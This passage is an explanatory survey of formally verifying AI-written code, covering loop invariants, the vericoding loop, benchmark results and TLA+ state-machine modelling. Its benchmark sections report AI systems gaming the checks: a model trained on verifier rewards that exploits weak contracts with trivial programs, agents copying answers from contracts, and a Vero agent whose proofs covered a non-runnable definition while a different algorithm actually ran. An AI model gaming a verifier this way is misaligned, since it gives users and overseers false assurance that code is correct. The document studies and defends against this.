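- One pass: if b = 5i, i ≤ n and i < n, then b + 5 = 5(i + 1) and i + 1 ≤ n. This is true for whole numbers.
- Exit: if b = 5i, i ≤ n and i ≥ n, then b = 5n. This is true because i must equal n.

Koenig and Leino use a similar counting loop to show how easily an invariant goes wrong. Without the clause i ≤ n, the verifier can't prove the postcondition when the loop exits, because the rest of the invariant allows i = n + 1, even though the program never reaches that value. If the clause is i < n instead, the verifier can't prove that every pass preserves the invariant, because the last pass takes i from n − 1 to n. In both cases the verifier rejects correct code until someone supplies a better invariant.

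A bad invariant can't get wrong code accepted. Suppose the AI writes b := b + 4. The invariant b = 5i then fails after one pass. The invariant b = 4i holds after every pass but doesn't imply the postcondition at the exit, since 4n isn't 5n unless n is zero. The AI could also offer the invariant "false". A false statement implies anything, so the second and third formulas would be true, but the first would fail because "false" is not true when the loop starts.

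Together, the three formulas form a proof by induction that the postcondition is true if the loop ends. Any invariant that satisfies all three is good enough, whoever wrote it, so the person who wrote the contract doesn't need to write or even read the invariants. The same is true of lemmas and intermediate assertions, because the verifier proves each one before using it. Assumptions are an exception, and a vericoding system has to forbid the line "assume false" because it makes everything after it provable.

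### The vericoding loop

The first section described this procedure briefly. Bursuc and colleagues give it as an algorithm, which runs as follows for a contract, a language model and a budget of k attempts:

1. Put the file with the contract into a prompt, with a marked hole wherever code, helper functions or proofs are missing.
2. Get one piece of text from the model for each hole, and insert the pieces into the original file.
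3. Search the pieces for forbidden constructs.
4. Run the verifier on the completed file.
5. If steps 3 and 4 both find nothing wrong, stop and return the file as a success.
6. Otherwise, write a new prompt with the original file, the failed version and the error messages from both steps, and go back to step 2.
7. After k failed attempts, stop and return the last version as a failure.

The limit was usually five attempts, but it was 10 for a harder set of tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. The system rebuilds the file from the original in each round, so the text of the contract stays the same whatever the model returns. The model may change its code as well as its proof, which is sensible because a simple algorithm is often easier to prove correct than a fast one.

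In Lean, the model may leave a proof unfinished in an early round to get feedback on the rest, but it must fill the gap before the file counts as a success. Each attempt at a task builds on the earlier ones, and Bursuc and colleagues suggest that a model may get locked into a bad approach. They didn't try restarting from scratch.

The fixed budget is needed because a verifier can confirm that a solution is correct, but its rejection of an attempt doesn't establish that no solution exists.

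### Solvers and written-out proofs

Bursuc and colleagues ran this loop in three languages, and one of their tasks shows the differences well. The AI has to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits with the lowest digit first. The contract defines a list's value recursively, as the first digit plus twice the value of the rest. It requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and its value to equal the sum of the inputs' values.

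In Dafny, this contract goes above the function. The AI writes the body with its loop invariants and perhaps a few lemmas, and a solver completes the proof. Verus works in much the same way for Rust code. The contract can use unlimited mathematical integers, but the running code uses Rust's fixed-size integers, so the AI also has to prove that no calculation overflows.

In Dafny, the ledger's sum B(to) + amount can be arbitrarily large. In Verus, with unsigned 64-bit balances, the proof fails until something guarantees that the sum is at most 2^64 − 1, which the contract doesn't yet do. One solution is to require that the total of all balances fits into 64 bits. The receiver's new balance can't exceed that total, because the amount is at most the sender's balance, the accounts differ and no balance is negative.

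In Lean, the function, the theorem that states its contract and the proof are separate pieces of text. The proof is a series of commands called *tactics*. Each tactic replaces the current goal with simpler ones, until none are left. One line of such a proof might split the goal into the cases `from ≠ to` and `from = to`, which a solver would do on its own.

In one task, GPT-5 had to write code to compute a variation on the Fibonacci numbers that starts with 0, 0, 2, 0, after which each term is the sum of the previous four. The contract defined the correct values but not how to compute them. GPT-5 wrote a helper function that keeps four consecutive terms and moves them along by one at each step. It then proved by induction that after n steps, these are the terms from n to n + 3, so the first of them is the answer. The four given values make this true at the start. At each later step, three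 terms carry over and the fourth follows from the definition. This is the same kind of reasoning as a loop invariant, except that the induction is written out.

A solver saves a lot of this work. When it fails, though, the error message usually shows which condition it could not prove but not which step is missing, and a small change to the code can make a quick proof time out. Lean needs more text but can display the remaining goals after every tactic, which human users rely on constantly. The models in this experiment received the proof state only five times per task, which may be part of why they did worst in Lean (the next section gives the success rates).

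The two approaches also overlap. Lean has some tactics that search for proofs automatically, and its new `mvcgen` feature lets users state contracts as Hoare triples. In Dafny and Verus, the AI has to write the lemmas that the solver can't find.

### What a pass guarantees

Suppose the AI deletes the body of the loop that pays out 5 coins at a time. If n is positive, the program now loops forever and pays nothing. But the invariant is still true at the start, an empty body preserves it, and the exit formula hasn't changed. All three formulas are true, so the verifier would prove that b = 5n for a program that never returns.

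This guarantee is called *partial correctness*, and it is all that a Hoare triple expresses. Barnett and Leino state that a program can be correct in their sense and still have runs that never end. *Total correctness* also guarantees that the program ends.

*Hoare Logic* (Maderbacher, 2023) gives the standard way to prove that a loop ends. Whoever annotates the loop supplies a *variant*, a whole-number expression that gets smaller with every pass and can't be negative when a pass begins. Since the variant can't decrease forever, the loop must end. For the coin loop, n − i works. If the loop body is deleted, n − i stays the same and the proof fails. For the division program in the first section, the variant is the remainder r, which falls by y with each pass, so the proof needs y > 0.

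Dafny requires a proof that every loop and recursive function terminates, although for common loops it can guess the variant from the loop's test. A programmer can opt out by writing `decreases *`. The Dafny documentation page *Termination* gives an example where this is unavoidable. The loop halves a number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1, until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture, which is still unproven, states that this loop ends for every positive starting number. Programmers also need to opt out for programs meant to run forever, such as one that processes a stream of incoming data. A function that contains such a loop must also be marked `decreases *`, so a reviewer can see from the top of the function that its postconditions are guaranteed only if it terminates.

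Verus gives a weaker guarantee that code terminates. By default it also requires a variant, but Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* explains that the check assumes every function the code calls also terminates. It describes the result as a lint (a warning about suspicious code), not a complete guarantee. Programmers can turn the check off.

Verus requires recursive functions that appear only in contracts and proofs to terminate, because a definition that never terminates would make every proof worthless. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel* gives the example of a function bogus(i) defined as bogus(i) + 1. If Verus accepted this definition, bogus(3) would equal bogus(3) + 1. Subtracting bogus(3) from both sides would give 0 = 1, from which anything can be proved.

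So if a verifier accepts a function, and everything the proof takes for granted is true, the following holds for every starting state that satisfies the precondition:

- The function never commits the run-time errors that the verifier checks for, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array.
- If it returns, its postcondition is true.
- It does return, provided that the verifier has checked termination for the function and for everything it calls.

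The guarantee doesn't cover calls that violate the precondition, which only unverified code can make. If an unverified web page calls the four-line version of transfer with Alice as both sender and receiver, the function will create 30 coins, and its proof will still be valid. Calls from unverified code therefore need an ordinary run-time check first, as user input does in Eiffel.

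## How often AI systems meet a formal contract

How often AI-written code passes a verifier depends heavily on the verifier, the number of attempts and the size of the program. Published success rates range from zero to over 90%, so a rate means little without those details.

### The 2025 baseline

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published 12,504 contracts: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They collected them from verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and had language models translate many of them between the three languages. They then ran nine models through the vericoding loop on the contracts that passed quality checks, usually with five attempts per task.

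| Language | Tasks in the main test | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | About 2,300 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The right-hand column counts a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. Getting those results requires running all nine, with up to 45 attempts on most tasks. The Lean row leaves out another 4,006 tasks because their contracts were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. Of those tasks, 41.8% were solved by at least one model.

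The gap between the languages has more to do with the tools than with the problems. In Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks written for Lean, at least one model solved 25.4% of the tasks in the original Lean, 46.8% in the Verus translation and 87.3% in the Dafny translation. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models did poorly in Lean because their Lean training was mostly on mathematical theorems. Verus is newer and has less material to learn from, and its users also have to rule out overflow.

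Some successful solutions met a contract that didn't describe the intended task. Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% of the contracts were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations, many of them in Verus. The sample is small, but it suggests that about a quarter of the successes solved a different problem from the one the original author intended.

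These rates are now out of date. Even before the test, models were improving quickly at the simpler task of adding annotations to finished Dafny code. The best single model's score on 782 programs rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the September 2025 paper. Most later studies have given the models more attempts, more help from tools or much larger programs.

### Prose descriptions and formal input

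The Verina tasks come with descriptions in ordinary language, so Bursuc and colleagues also tried adding these to the prompt. This didn't help significantly. The share of tasks that at least one model solved fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. They did not repeat the experiment on the rest of the benchmark.

In a study of C programs, *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) found that the form of the input mattered a good deal. VeriFast is a verifier based on *separation logic*, in which a contract also states which parts of memory a function may use. This suits programs that link pieces of data with pointers, but it requires a lot of annotation. One function that adds an item to the end of a list has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of annotation.

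The study used 303 functions from 60 programs. The C code already existed, and the models had to write whatever was missing for VeriFast to accept it. They received each function in three versions:

- With the intended behaviour described in prose, 24.6% of the outputs verified.
- With the intended behaviour stated as formal preconditions and postconditions, 29.5% verified.
- With those conditions plus technical ones, such as which memory the program has allocated and how large a number can get, 39.9% verified.

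Overall, 855 of 2,727 outputs (31.4%) verified. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one attempt each, without feedback from the verifier. The overall rate is therefore weak evidence of what current agents can do, but the comparison between the three versions is still useful.

The two findings are consistent. In the vericoding test, the model got prose in addition to a complete contract, so the prose could only repeat what it already had. In the VeriFast study, the prose replaced the contract, so the model had to write the conditions itself before it could prove them. Models seem to benefit from a precise statement of what they have to prove, and a prose description seems to add little once they have one.

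A pass is also weaker evidence of correct code when the model starts from prose, because the model sometimes writes preconditions and postconditions weaker than the intended ones. It did so in 114 of the 909 outputs from prose, but in only 2 of the 1,818 from formal input. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a partial exception to the pattern, since it verified slightly more functions from prose (26.1%) than from the formal conditions without the technical ones (24.1%).

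Fan and colleagues also repaired 354 failed outputs by hand and classified the 1,652 errors in them. Only 6% were logical mistakes. Another 23% were syntax or type errors, and the remaining 71% were missing steps that the verifier needed. In one case, VeriFast had established that a data structure was empty, but it needed a line of annotation to apply the definition that stated what followed from that. A model given the verifier's response can often fix an error like this on its next attempt, although VeriFast's messages about memory tend not to identify the cause.

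### More attempts and better feedback

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) gave models far more attempts. The system produces *imperative* code, which changes variables and arrays step by step, as most existing software does. The contract, code and invariants are written in Velvet, a language built inside Lean. A solver first tries to prove the formulas derived from them. The model then proves the rest with Lean's tactics, guided by the goals that Lean displays.

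In the simpler of two setups, a single agent goes through the vericoding loop for up to 32 rounds. In the other, the system gives each unproved formula to a separate agent. If an agent decides its formula can't be proved, it requests a change to the code or the invariants. Each formula has a name based on its invariant, so the system can reuse finished proofs after the change.

The simpler method worked better for three of the four main models. With 16 independent runs of 32 rounds per task, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1% of the tasks in Verina and 62.1% of those in a translated version of CLEVER, a 161-task benchmark. GPT-5 solved 64.6% and 53.8%, respectively.

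GPT-5 had solved only 14.3% of the Verina tasks in Lean in the 2025 vericoding test. The two tests required different kinds of code, so the comparison is rough. But both used the same model, so the improvement presumably came from the solver, the feedback and a limit of 512 attempts instead of five.

Gloeckle and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau as they increased the budget over several orders of magnitude. With a fixed number of calls, a single agent did best when it gave up after 6 to 16 rounds and started again from scratch, which supports the worry that a model can get stuck on a bad approach. The method with separate agents benefited more from long runs. When GPT-5 used it on CLEVER, a second start became worthwhile only after about 1,200 calls, compared with 22 for the single agent.

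The 74.1% includes tasks that the AI solved by proving that no program could meet the contract. To do so, it had to prove that

there is an input x such that P(x) is true and, for every output y, Q(x, y) is false,

where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. The ledger contract that permits transfers from an account to itself is an example, with x as a transfer of 30 from Alice to Alice. Twelve of Verina's 189 contracts turned out to be impossible in this way. That is about 6% of the total, so Opus 4.5 produced verified programs for roughly 68% of the tasks.

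A bigger problem for the measurement is that models can sometimes copy the answer from the contract, because the postcondition contains an expression that calculates it. For example, one Verina contract is for a function that counts how many numbers in a list are below a threshold. It requires the result to equal a Lean expression that does this counting. A model can paste the expression into the function body, which leaves nothing to prove. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore required the program to do the work itself with loops and variables, and had a language model judge whether it did. In a test with GPT-5, this requirement reduced the success rate from 75.1% to 51.9%. All the WybeCoder rates given above were measured with this requirement. Gloeckle and colleagues also cite a result of 96.8% on Verina from Harmonic, an AI company, but point out that nobody outside the company can tell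 how much of it came from copying.

Copying the expression from the contract is harmless if it runs fast enough and the user only wants correct code, but then whoever wrote the contract has already written the program.

Sorting was at the limit of what the system could verify. It verified simple methods such as insertion sort, but it failed on Heapsort until a person split the program into three functions and wrote a contract for each. It then succeeded, using 357 agents in total. After a person did the same for Quicksort and Mergesort, one of the three functions in each was still unverified.

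### Training on the verifier's verdicts

A verifier's verdict is automatic and costs little, so it can also serve as a training signal. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, used it to train Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, on 618 Dafny tasks. Another 265 tasks were for evaluation only. In the initial version, each step of training went as follows:

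1. The model writes eight solutions to a task.
2. A script checks each solution for tampering with the contract or the proof, then runs Dafny.
3. A solution scores 1 if it verifies, 0.1 if it only compiles and 0 otherwise.
4. The training makes solutions that scored above the average of the eight more likely, and the others less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on the solution's *advantage*:

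advantage = (score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight scores

If two of eight solutions verify and the other six only compile, the average score is 0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.39. Each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail in the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is a problem for a model that can solve almost none of the tasks at the start of training.

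The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had partly learned to exploit weak contracts by writing trivial programs that met the conditions without solving the problem. The script could not prevent this because the contract was unchanged and the proof was valid. Tan then removed the underspecified tasks and let the model see the verifier's errors over several rounds. On the filtered tasks, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results come from different sets of tasks, but the later one is the better measure of what the model learned.

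Tan also improved results in Lean without training the model. His system breaks a hard proof into smaller goals, works on each separately and repairs the ones that fail. It passed 69.2% of a pilot set of vericoding tasks, compared with 46.2% when the same model tried to repair its whole solution. On Verina, it solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Results were still weak on proofs from the verification of curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography.

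### Whole repositories

In a real project, the proofs of many functions depend on one another, and a change to one function can break proofs in other files. *Vero*, from August 2026, tests whether agents can handle this. It contains 43 repositories rebuilt in Lean, 30 from Python libraries and 13 from projects that people had already specified in Dafny, Verus or Coq, another proof language. The repositories include a shortest-path library, an implementation of RSA encryption and a blockchain deposit system.

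The 43 repositories average 2,899 lines of original code, and the largest has almost 57,000. Together they have 743 functions and 2,705 conditions to prove about them, with up to 203 conditions in one repository.

The benchmark has two modes. In code-and-proof mode, the agent writes every function and proves every condition. In proof-only mode, it gets working code and writes only the proofs. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every condition, because the code may violate an unproved condition. Each agent had 90 minutes per repository and full access to Lean. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the two Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

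| Agent | Repositories solved, code and proof | Conditions proved | Repositories solved, proof only | Conditions proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 of 43 | 87% | 25 of 43 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 60% | 10 of 43 | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 65% | 6 of 43 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 47% | 2 of 43 | 46% |

An average repository has about 63 conditions. If failures were spread evenly and independently, an agent that proves 87% of conditions would finish a repository of that size about once in 5,000 tries. GPT-5.5 finished 27 repositories because its failures were clustered in certain repositories. Every agent failed on the same ten repositories in both modes, and those ten contain all 219 conditions that no agent proved. Running several agents doesn't help much, since the weaker ones finished no repository that GPT-5.5 at very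 high effort had failed to finish in both modes.

The time limit explains part of the gap between the agents. In code-and-proof mode, GPT-5.5 at very high effort typically had over 800 lines of proof after two minutes, while Opus 4.8 had fewer than 200 after half an hour and was still writing when time ran out. Effort mattered more than price. Moving GPT-5.5 from medium to very high effort roughly tripled the cost but raised the number of solved repositories from 2 to 27. This came to about $106 per solved repository, though much of the cost data is estimated.

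Letting an agent write its own code can make the proofs much easier. One repository contains a program that uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but complicated, to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. In proof-only mode, every agent got stuck at 12 of its 19 conditions. In code-and-proof mode, three of the four agents instead wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved all 19. This program is easy to prove correct because it does almost exactly what the contract describes. The contract didn't require the program to be fast, and with 20 workers and 20 jobs there are about 2.4 × 10^18 assignments to try, so it would never finish in practice.

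Writing the code also creates new ways to fail. Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 conditions for a data-compression library when it had the original code. When it had to write the code itself, it left three functions empty, the project didn't compile, and it scored zero. Across all agents and repositories, 17 attempts succeeded only when the agent was given the code, and 13 succeeded only when it had to write the code itself.

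The agents failed in different ways. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had written no proof for about 78% of the conditions they left unsolved. GPT-5.5 at very high effort had usually written one. A third of its failures were proofs or code that didn't compile, and the grader rejected another 14% as cheating.

"Cheating" is a harsh word for most of those rejections. The most common cause was a Lean command that checks every case by running compiled code, which means trusting the compiler as well as Lean's proof checker. GPT-5.5 used it to prove a true statement about the 58 characters of an encoding, and lost credit for 28 conditions as a result.

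The benchmark's developers also found a more serious trick in an agent's function for the length of the shortest path through a network. The agent defined the result as "whichever number satisfies the contract", which Lean accepts as a definition even though no computer can run it. It then attached an ordinary algorithm for Lean to run instead. The proofs were valid, but they covered only the definition, not the algorithm. The algorithm gave the right answer on 20,440 test networks, so testing would not have exposed the trick. The grader now rejects any submission that uses this feature in its implementation files.

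Sometimes the contract was wrong. *Vero* also accepts a proof that a condition is impossible, that two conditions conflict or that the supplied code violates a condition. During development, agents used such proofs to find 38 defective conditions in nine of the repositories, even though people had reviewed the conditions by hand. One pair required a decoder both to accept the character "=" as padding and to reject it. The developers fixed all 38 before the final test. Together with Verina's twelve impossible contracts, this suggests that any agent with a frozen contract should have a way to prove that the contract is wrong.

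### What predicts failure

Proving code correct is usually harder for models than writing it. Bursuc and colleagues found that models easily wrote implementations but struggled with the loop invariants, assertions and tactics needed to verify them. The VeriFast study gives a rough idea of which programs are hard to prove correct. Models verified 51.2% of functions with fairly simple use of memory, 30.9% of those that needed recursive definitions, 12.3% of those with concurrency (several parts running at once) and 11.4% of those with loops.

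Length is a less reliable guide to whether code will verify. In the vericoding test, longer generated code was less likely to verify, perhaps only because harder problems need more code. Contract length predicted very little, since a short contract can require a very hard proof and a long one may be mostly definitions. In *Vero*, solved and unsolved repositories contained similar amounts of agent-written code, but the solved ones had about twice as much proof.

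Most of that extra proof consists of lemmas that several conditions share. In a typical solved repository, over 70% of the proof text was in lemmas the agent had come up with itself. The number of lemmas that build on one another is a good predictor of failure. In code-and-proof mode, other agents proved 84% of the conditions that GPT-5.5 had proved without a lemma, but only 51% of those where it had needed a chain of four or more.

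The blockchain deposit system shows why these chains are hard to find. One condition states that making a batch of deposits has the same effect as making them one at a time. Direct induction on the number of deposits fails because the inductive step needs facts about the state after the previous deposit that the condition doesn't include. GPT-5.5 had to find a stronger statement that combined five facts and prove that instead. Its proofs for this repository came to 6,052 lines.

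Agents also tend to settle on their code early and keep trying to prove things about it, even when changing the code would be easier. In one repository, Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a small function and then needed a lemma showing that it matched the contract's version. It attempted the lemma in 16 separate files. The lemma would have been trivial if Opus 4.8 had used the contract's version as its code.

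In *Vero*, conditions that call the same function repeatedly failed 11.7 percentage points more often than others in the same repository, and conditions that use a definition supplied with the contract failed 14.9 points more often. Whether a condition mentioned several functions or another module made little difference to the failure rate.

The clearest case is a small blockchain program for a piggy bank, with 23 conditions. In both modes, all four agents proved the same 17 and failed to prove the other six. The 17 each concern a single call. For example, one requires that depositing a negative amount fail. The other six concern every state the blockchain can reach or a whole sequence of steps. One requires the balance recorded by the program to match the balance on the blockchain whenever no payments are pending. Proving this takes an invariant that every possible step preserves, and none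 of the agents found one.

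## State machines and system-wide invariants

A contract on a single function relates only the state before a call to the state after it, so it is a poor fit for conditions like the six that no agent could prove about the piggy bank. A system can break an important rule even when every one of its functions meets its contract.

For example, suppose a shop has captured 100 from a customer's card, meaning that it has actually collected the money. Refunds take a few days, so the payment system handles each one in two steps. Request(x) tells the bank to send x back, and Settle(x) records that the bank has done so. Let c be the money captured, r the money already refunded and p the money in pending refunds. A reasonable first attempt at the two contracts, with x always a positive whole number, is:

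- Request(x) needs r + x ≤ c and adds x to p.
- Settle(x) needs x ≤ p and moves x from p to r.

The customer can now request a refund of 60 and, before it settles, request another 60. Both requests meet the precondition because r is still 0. Once both settle, the customer has 120 back, although each function met its contract. If the first refund had settled before the second request, the system would have refused the second, because 60 + 60 is more than 100. The fault appears only in some orders of events, so someone who checks the functions one at a time can easily miss it.

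### Stating the permitted steps

A state machine makes the order of events part of the contract. Here a state consists of the three numbers c, r and p. The starting state is c = 100, r = 0 and p = 0, and c never changes. The corrected steps count pending refunds as well:

- Request(x) needs r + p + x ≤ c and adds x to p.
- Settle(x) needs x ≤ p and moves x from p to r.

These conditions determine which sequences are possible, so nobody has to list them. Settle can't come first, because p is still 0. After Request(60), the machine permits Request(40) but not a second Request(60), whether or not the first refund has settled.

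*Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes a state machine as a graph. Each state is a point, each permitted step is an arrow, and a *behaviour* is any path along the arrows.

Practitioners call the written description of a state machine a *model*. In this section, *model* has that meaning, and "AI" or "agent" means the system that writes code.

### Inductive invariants

The shop must never refund more than it captured (r ≤ c). The corrected steps keep this true in every reachable state, but a verifier can't prove it directly.

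The difficulty is the same as with loop invariants. The verifier has no information about which states are reachable, so it checks whether one step could break the invariant from any state that satisfies it. The state c = 100, r = 100, p = 10 satisfies r ≤ c. Settle(10) is permitted there, since 10 ≤ p, and it raises r to 110. The machine can never reach that state, but the invariant doesn't exclude it.

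An invariant is *inductive* if it holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it. The stronger condition r + p ≤ c, together with p ≥ 0, is inductive:

- Start: 0 + 0 ≤ c.
- Request(x): the new sum is r + p + x, which the step's own condition limits to c.
- Settle(x): the new sum is (r + x) + (p − x), which is the same as before. Because x ≤ p, the new p is not negative.

It also implies the shop's rule, because if r + p ≤ c and p ≥ 0, then r ≤ c. The proof covers every possible c and any number of refunds.

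A person must take responsibility for r ≤ c, because it expresses what the shop wants and no tool can confirm that it is the right rule. If someone wrote r ≤ 2c by mistake, the proof would still succeed. The AI can be left to find r + p ≤ c, because the verifier rejects bad suggestions. The person must also make sure that the steps match what the bank and the shop really do, or the proof will be about some other system.

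For realistic systems, finding the stronger condition can take experts weeks or months. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, first tried asking an AI for one. They tested this on two-phase commit, a protocol in which several computers agree to either all commit a transaction or all abort it. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed a complete invariant and tried again whenever a checker returned a counterexample, but it ran out of time after 44 attempts.

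Each proposal had between 13 and 26 clauses, and many of them were correct. But the AI kept adding clauses that were too strong. Under one of these, the coordinator sends an abort signal only if some computer has not voted yes. This is false if every computer votes yes and one of them then crashes. A single false clause makes the whole invariant fail, and the counterexample doesn't show which clause caused the failure.

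Cao and colleagues then used *IC3*, an existing algorithm that breaks the search into small pieces. It finds one state from which the rule could fail and traces it back until it finds no earlier state. The AI must then propose a clause that excludes only that kind of state, and a checker tests the clause before adding it to the invariant.

The same reasoning works by hand for refunds. The bad state r = 100, p = 10 could have come from r = 40, p = 70 through Settle(60), which could have come from r = 0, p = 110 through Settle(40). No step leads to r = 0, p = 110, because Request can't raise r + p above 100. The clause r + p ≤ c excludes all three states.

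For two-phase commit, this method took 171 seconds and two calls to the AI, and produced eight extra clauses. It found invariants for all 29 protocols that Cao and colleagues tried. They found each invariant on small instances with a few computers, then used TLAPS, a proof system for the TLA+ language, to prove it for any number of computers.

### Model checking in TLA+ and Quint

TLA+, designed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, is a language for describing state machines in ordinary mathematics. In TLA+, the step Request(x) is one logical statement:

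`r + p + x <= c /\ p' = p + x /\ r' = r /\ c' = c`

The symbol `/\` means "and", and a prime marks the value after the step, as B′ did in the ledger's contract. The first part is the condition for taking the step, and the rest describes its effect. Quint is a newer language based on the same logic, with a syntax closer to a programming language's. It comes with a model checker and a simulator, which tries sample paths.

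TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, applies every permitted step to the starting state, then to each new state it finds, and checks the invariant in each one. If a state breaks the invariant, TLC returns the path that led there. For the faulty first version of the refund contracts, a shortest such path would be Request(100), Request(1), Settle(101). If TLC runs out of new states without finding a violation, the invariant holds in every reachable state of that model. The invariant doesn't have to be inductive, because TLC visits only reachable states. TLC can therefore confirm r ≤ c without anyone having thought of r + p ≤ c.

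The search needs limits, however. One order with c = 100 has 5,151 reachable combinations of r and p, two independent orders have about 27 million, and three have about 137 billion. People therefore choose small values, such as c = 3, which gives 10 states for one order and 1,000 for three. Small values often expose a bad rule, but the result covers only the sizes searched, so a bug that needs four servers won't appear in a model with three.

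Apalache, another model checker for TLA+, turns a chosen number of steps into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver, as the verifiers described earlier do, instead of listing states one by one. This can cover many more values at once, but only up to that number of steps. An inductive invariant removes the limit, because the solver then has to check only one arbitrary step.

### Safety and liveness

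The rule r ≤ c is a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. If a safety property fails, a finite run can show it. A *liveness property* is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as every pending refund settling. No finite run can disprove this, since a pending refund might still settle later. The counterexample is an endless run, which a model checker usually displays as a path that ends in a loop or stops making progress.

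The refund machine doesn't yet have this liveness property, because nothing in it forces a settlement to happen. The model needs a *fairness assumption*, for example that if a pending refund could be settled at every moment from now on, the bank will eventually settle it. No proof about the shop's code can guarantee this, because it depends on the bank.

Proof tools for liveness are less mature. Strelbytska, Mészáros and Szilágyi (2026) argue in *TLA-Verus* that neither TLC nor TLAPS can satisfactorily prove arbitrary liveness properties. Their system translates TLA+ models into Verus, where AI agents produce machine-checked proofs of safety and liveness.

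Safety properties alone can be too easy to satisfy. A payment system that rejects every refund never refunds too much. It also satisfies the liveness property above, because no refund is ever pending. A person can guard against this by using the model checker to search for a path to a state that should be reachable, such as one with r = 100. If no such path exists, the model is too strict.

### When two servers read the same balance

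In the model, Request is *atomic*, meaning that the machine tests the condition and changes p in a single step, and nothing can happen in between. Real code usually reads the numbers from a database, tests them and then writes the result.

Suppose two servers each handle a refund request for 60 at nearly the same time. Both read r = 0 and p = 0, so both requests pass the check that 0 + 0 + 60 is at most 100. Each server then sends the bank an instruction to pay 60 and writes p = 60. The bank pays out 120, but the database contains r = 0 and p = 60, so even the strong invariant appears to hold. The problem shows up only when the bank reports the second payment and no pending refund is left to match it.

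TLC would not find this path in the original model, because the model doesn't include it. Someone has to split Request into a read and a write, and give each server its own copy of the numbers it has read. TLC would then find the double refund almost immediately, provided the model also tracks payments sent to the bank. The usual fix in the code is to have the database do the test and the update in one step, for example by adding 60 to p only if r + p + 60 is at most c, and to contact the bank only if that succeeds.

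In *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, Eisele (2026) reports the same fault in a smaller setting. He sketched an inventory system in which two callers try to take the last item and stock must never be negative. A coding agent wrote the Java code, the formal models and a proof. In the simple version of the code, both callers read a stock of one before either subtracts, so stock falls to −1. The code used a Java type whose individual operations are atomic, but it checked the stock and subtracted from it in two separate operations.

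The bug depends on timing, so Eisele's test makes both callers wait after they have checked the stock, then releases them. This makes the failure happen on every run. A separate test tried a thousand stock values on the rule "if stock is positive, subtract one", but this kind of test can't reveal the race because it makes only one call at a time.

Eisele also noted that a method could keep stock from going negative by refusing every reservation. He therefore listed further requirements: callers must be able to reserve available stock, and each successful reservation must use one item. He still had to read the definitions himself, because the agent wrote the code, the models and the proof, and the same misunderstanding could appear in all of them.

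### Linking the code to the model

A sound model is of little use if the code doesn't follow it. Strelbytska and colleagues point out that TLA+ has no built-in way to detect when code and model diverge. Developers can use four main methods to keep the two consistent.

| Method | What it does | What happens with the double refund |
|---|---|---|
| Trace validation | Checks recorded runs of the code against the model | It rejects the second request, if a recorded run includes the race |
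| Test generation | Makes the code follow paths from the model | It misses the race if each test finishes one step before starting the next |
| Deriving the code | Produces the code from the model | The race can remain in the code around the derived part |
| Refinement proof | Proves that every step of the code matches the model | The proof fails until the code closes the gap |

Davis explains the first two methods by comparing the set of behaviours the code can produce with the set the model permits. The code *refines* the model if the model permits everything the code can do. Trace validation is a search for something the code does that the model forbids, while test generation is a search for something the model permits that the code can't do. The code produces the double refund and the model forbids it, so generated tests are the wrong tool for finding it.

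Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020) tried both methods on MongoDB's products. People wrote the code and the models, but the results are relevant to AI-written code because the obstacles involved the models.

A team tried trace validation on the MongoDB server, where several servers that store the same database elect a leader and copy its log. The model had a safety property, that the system never loses a committed write, and a liveness property, that every server eventually learns which writes are committed. The team added logging to the server, ran about 300 existing tests and a randomised one, and converted the logs into sequences of states for the model checker TLC to check against the model.

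After ten weeks, they had not matched a single trace to the model. They spent a month working out how to record all the variables at one moment in a program with many parallel threads. The other main obstacle was a difference in atomicity. In the real system, an old leader steps down and then a new one takes over, but the model treated these as one step. The team had known about this from the start and tried to hide it while processing the logs. Davis concluded that they should have changed the model instead. If he started again, he would make the model and the code agree from the beginning, fix any discrepancy right away, and model events that are easy to observe, such as network messages.

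Test generation worked much better on MongoDB's mobile database, where several devices can edit the same data offline and must later agree on the result. The company had rewritten the server in Go while the devices still used C++, so the merging rules existed in both languages. Max Hirschhorn spent two weeks translating the 21 most complicated rules, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+. TLC crashed on one combination of edits, which revealed an infinite recursion in the real algorithm.

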